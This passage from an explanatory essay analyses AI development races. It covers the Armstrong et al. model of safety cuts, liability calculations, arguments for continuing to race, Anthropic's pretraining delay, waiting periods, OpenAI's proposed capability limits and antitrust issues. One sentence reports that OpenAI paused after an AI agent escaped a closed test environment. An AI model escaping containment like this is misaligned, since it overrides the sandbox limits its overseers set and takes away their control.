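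As safety falls, winning is worth less. At a safety level of 0.75, the gain from another small cut is 0.02 × 0.75 = 0.015, which equals the loss from that cut, so both teams stop there. They still have equal chances of winning, but there is now a 25% chance of disaster. Each team's expected payoff is 0.375, instead of the 0.5 it would be if both had stayed fully safe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, describes the same problem, in which all companies invest less in safety than they would prefer while keeping roughly the same places in the race.

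When nobody knows anyone's capability, the risk is

1 − µ / (e × n)

or zero if µ is at least e × n. Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know their own capability and when they know everybody's. The table applies their formulas with µ at 1.5 (own calculation).

| | Nobody's capability is known | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
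| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |

Information raises the risk because a team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead. If e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.3, it can be sure of staying ahead only if its safety level is 0.3 or lower. Above that level, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety, and would want to.

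More teams usually mean more danger, but a larger field can be safer if capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. In that case only weak teams cut corners on safety, and the best of many teams is rarely weak. With µ at 6 and e at 0.5, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five (own calculation).

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity (e) by building trust, sharing technology or merging projects. They also suggest steering research towards methods where taking risks gives little advantage. Their model leaves out bystanders and has only one winner. A company that comes second in a commercial race can still make a good profit, so e may be well below 1 for companies and closer to 1 for hostile governments (own analysis).

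Recent work tests similar races in experiments. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a game in which two companies choose each round between safe development, which moves them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moves them 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Each unsafe choice raises the chance that the company loses everything it has earned, including the prize. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that people responded to their opponent's last move and were more likely to choose unsafe development when they were behind. A safety rule may therefore be hardest to enforce on trailing companies (own analysis).

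### Would full liability make the race safe? (own analysis)

If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, cutting safety might no longer be a cheap way to win. The dangerous part of the race would then disappear, leaving ordinary competition over quality and price.

Armstrong and colleagues' model can test this idea. Suppose the team that causes a disaster must pay bystanders D times the value of the prize. If e is 1 and nobody knows anyone's capability, each team chooses

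s = µ/n + D/(1 + D)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams and µ at 1.5, damages of a third of the prize are enough for full safety. With five teams, damages have to be 2.33 times the prize. If the prize is $500 billion, that means about $167 billion with two teams and $1.17 trillion with five. The idea therefore works in the model if the disaster is large enough and the company can pay.

A company that can lose only $50 billion has a D of 0.1, however large the disaster. At that value, the risk falls from 25% to 16% with two teams, and from 70% to 61% with five. Shared residual liability, under which other developers pay what the responsible one can't, would raise the amount at stake.

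Even a company that can pay in full may move too fast. In the earlier training run, $200 million of safety work would prevent $500 million of expected harm. Suppose the work also takes three months, during which customers worth $1 billion in profit switch to a rival whose model is equally good and safe.

| | Society | Company with full liability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harm avoided | +$500 million | +$500 million |
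| Cost of the safety work | −$200 million | −$200 million |
| Profit that moves to the rival | $0 | −$1,000 million |
| Total | +$300 million | −$700 million |

The company skips the work because, although liability makes it count the harm, it also counts the profit it would lose to the rival. A rule requiring every developer to do the same work would solve this, because no developer would fall behind by doing it. Full liability alone is enough only when the damages exceed the profit that a shortcut would take from rivals.

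Liability also has little effect on a rival in a country whose courts won't enforce it. Suppose a domestic company has an 80% chance of winning the race, and a foreign rival wins otherwise. The chance of disaster is 2% if the domestic company wins and 5% if the rival does, so the overall risk is 2.6%. If liability leads the domestic company to halve its own risk, but also delays it enough to lower its chance of winning to 60%, the overall risk is still 2.6%. If its chance of winning falls only to 70%, the overall risk drops to 2.2%.

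The threat of having to pay damages deters racing least when the winner would gain power. A government seeking military superiority doesn't weigh it against the damages a court might award, and a winner with enough power could ignore the court. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It adds that a race would leave less time for safety research, encourage secrecy and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate.

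### The case for continuing to race

Slowing down also has drawbacks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argues that not building AI would deprive people of such benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers, although building it too fast would be reckless. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power.

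If AI's benefits to Americans were worth $1 trillion a year, delaying AI by a year would cost about $1 trillion. At $10 million a life, and counting only the 340 million Americans alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of human extinction by 0.03 percentage points (own calculation). Someone could accept this arithmetic and still oppose a delay because they think a less careful developer would build the technology first, leaving the risk no lower.

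Whether a developer loses its lead by holding back depends partly on how its rivals make progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal.

A careful leader may also make others more careful. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety methods that Anthropic publishes, and they become more interested in a responsible practice when they lose recruits over it. Anthropic isn't paid for these benefits to others, so they are externalities too. Amodei admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

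In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Every developer can say that a rival would be more dangerous, but those claims can't all be true (own analysis).

### Delays by one company

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei, who calls the delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

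Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports a much smaller effect on the whole field. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic is still doing research during the delay.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve future models' capabilities. Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days for all frontier companies. The table compares these measures with the proposal in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) to limit the computing power that companies use for capabilities research. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much waiting periods would delay superintelligence (AI far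 more capable than people).

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
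| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | Rapid AI-driven progress | About a year |

All of these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or use its model, so they don't confirm one another. They also measure only lost time. Six weeks of better security could reduce the risk of theft even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have otherwise (own analysis).

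In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and then try to negotiate a slowdown with China. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable.

Their disagreement depends largely on how long it will take to make very capable AI safe. Lifland thinks it will take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. If a few extra months were enough, a slowdown by the United States alone could achieve much more.

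### Agreements and limits

Developers could avoid a race to the bottom by agreeing to stay safe, but each would be tempted to cheat. In the two-team example, a team that secretly cut safety while the other kept its promise would raise its payoff from 0.5 to 0.508. With a $500 billion prize, cheating would gain it about $4 billion. With five teams, the gain would be about $41 billion, because a cheat can take the prize from four rivals instead of one (own calculation). A fine would have to exceed these gains to deter cheating, and would have to be ten times as large if inspectors caught only one cheat in ten.

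OpenAI proposed an agreement of this kind on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI's leaders want AI companies to set shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI says its pause in September, after an AI agent escaped a closed test environment, came at "a real competitive cost". A shared limit would reduce this disadvantage by holding back rivals too.

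OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. According to Constantin, the proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without a checker and a penalty, the limit would do little to deter cheating (own analysis).

Larsen and Dean's proposal deals with checking more directly. Companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would verify the figures. In one illustration, a company cuts the share of its computing power used for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and shifts most of the difference to serving customers. These disclosures would also help rivals judge who was ahead, which can increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. But without them, a company couldn't know whether its rivals were keeping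 an agreement (own analysis).

### Antitrust law and the White House accord

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit output or raise prices, and an agreement to delay new models could look like one (own analysis). It may also be one, because companies could describe an agreement to raise prices as a safety measure. If the two companies in the subscription example agreed to go back to charging $100, they would gain $300 million between them and cost their customers $1.05 billion. In the race model, mergers that reduce five teams to two can cut the risk from 70% to 25%, but they also leave customers with fewer sellers.

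Congress could exempt agreements on testing, security and limits on dangerous capabilities from antitrust law while forbidding agreements on prices or customers. A legal limit would be simpler, because companies would obey a public rule instead of negotiating with one another. It would also bind newcomers and companies that refused to join an agreement.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker than that. Six AI companies signed it voluntarily (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It calls for internal controls and monitoring, independent audits, and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026)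 notes that federal legislation could follow, but for now the accord has no legal force.

These commitments cover how companies check their own systems but don't limit how fast they may develop new ones. A company that breaks them risks its reputation but pays no fine. The auditors could still help verify compliance with a stricter agreement, because they would already have access to the companies (own analysis).
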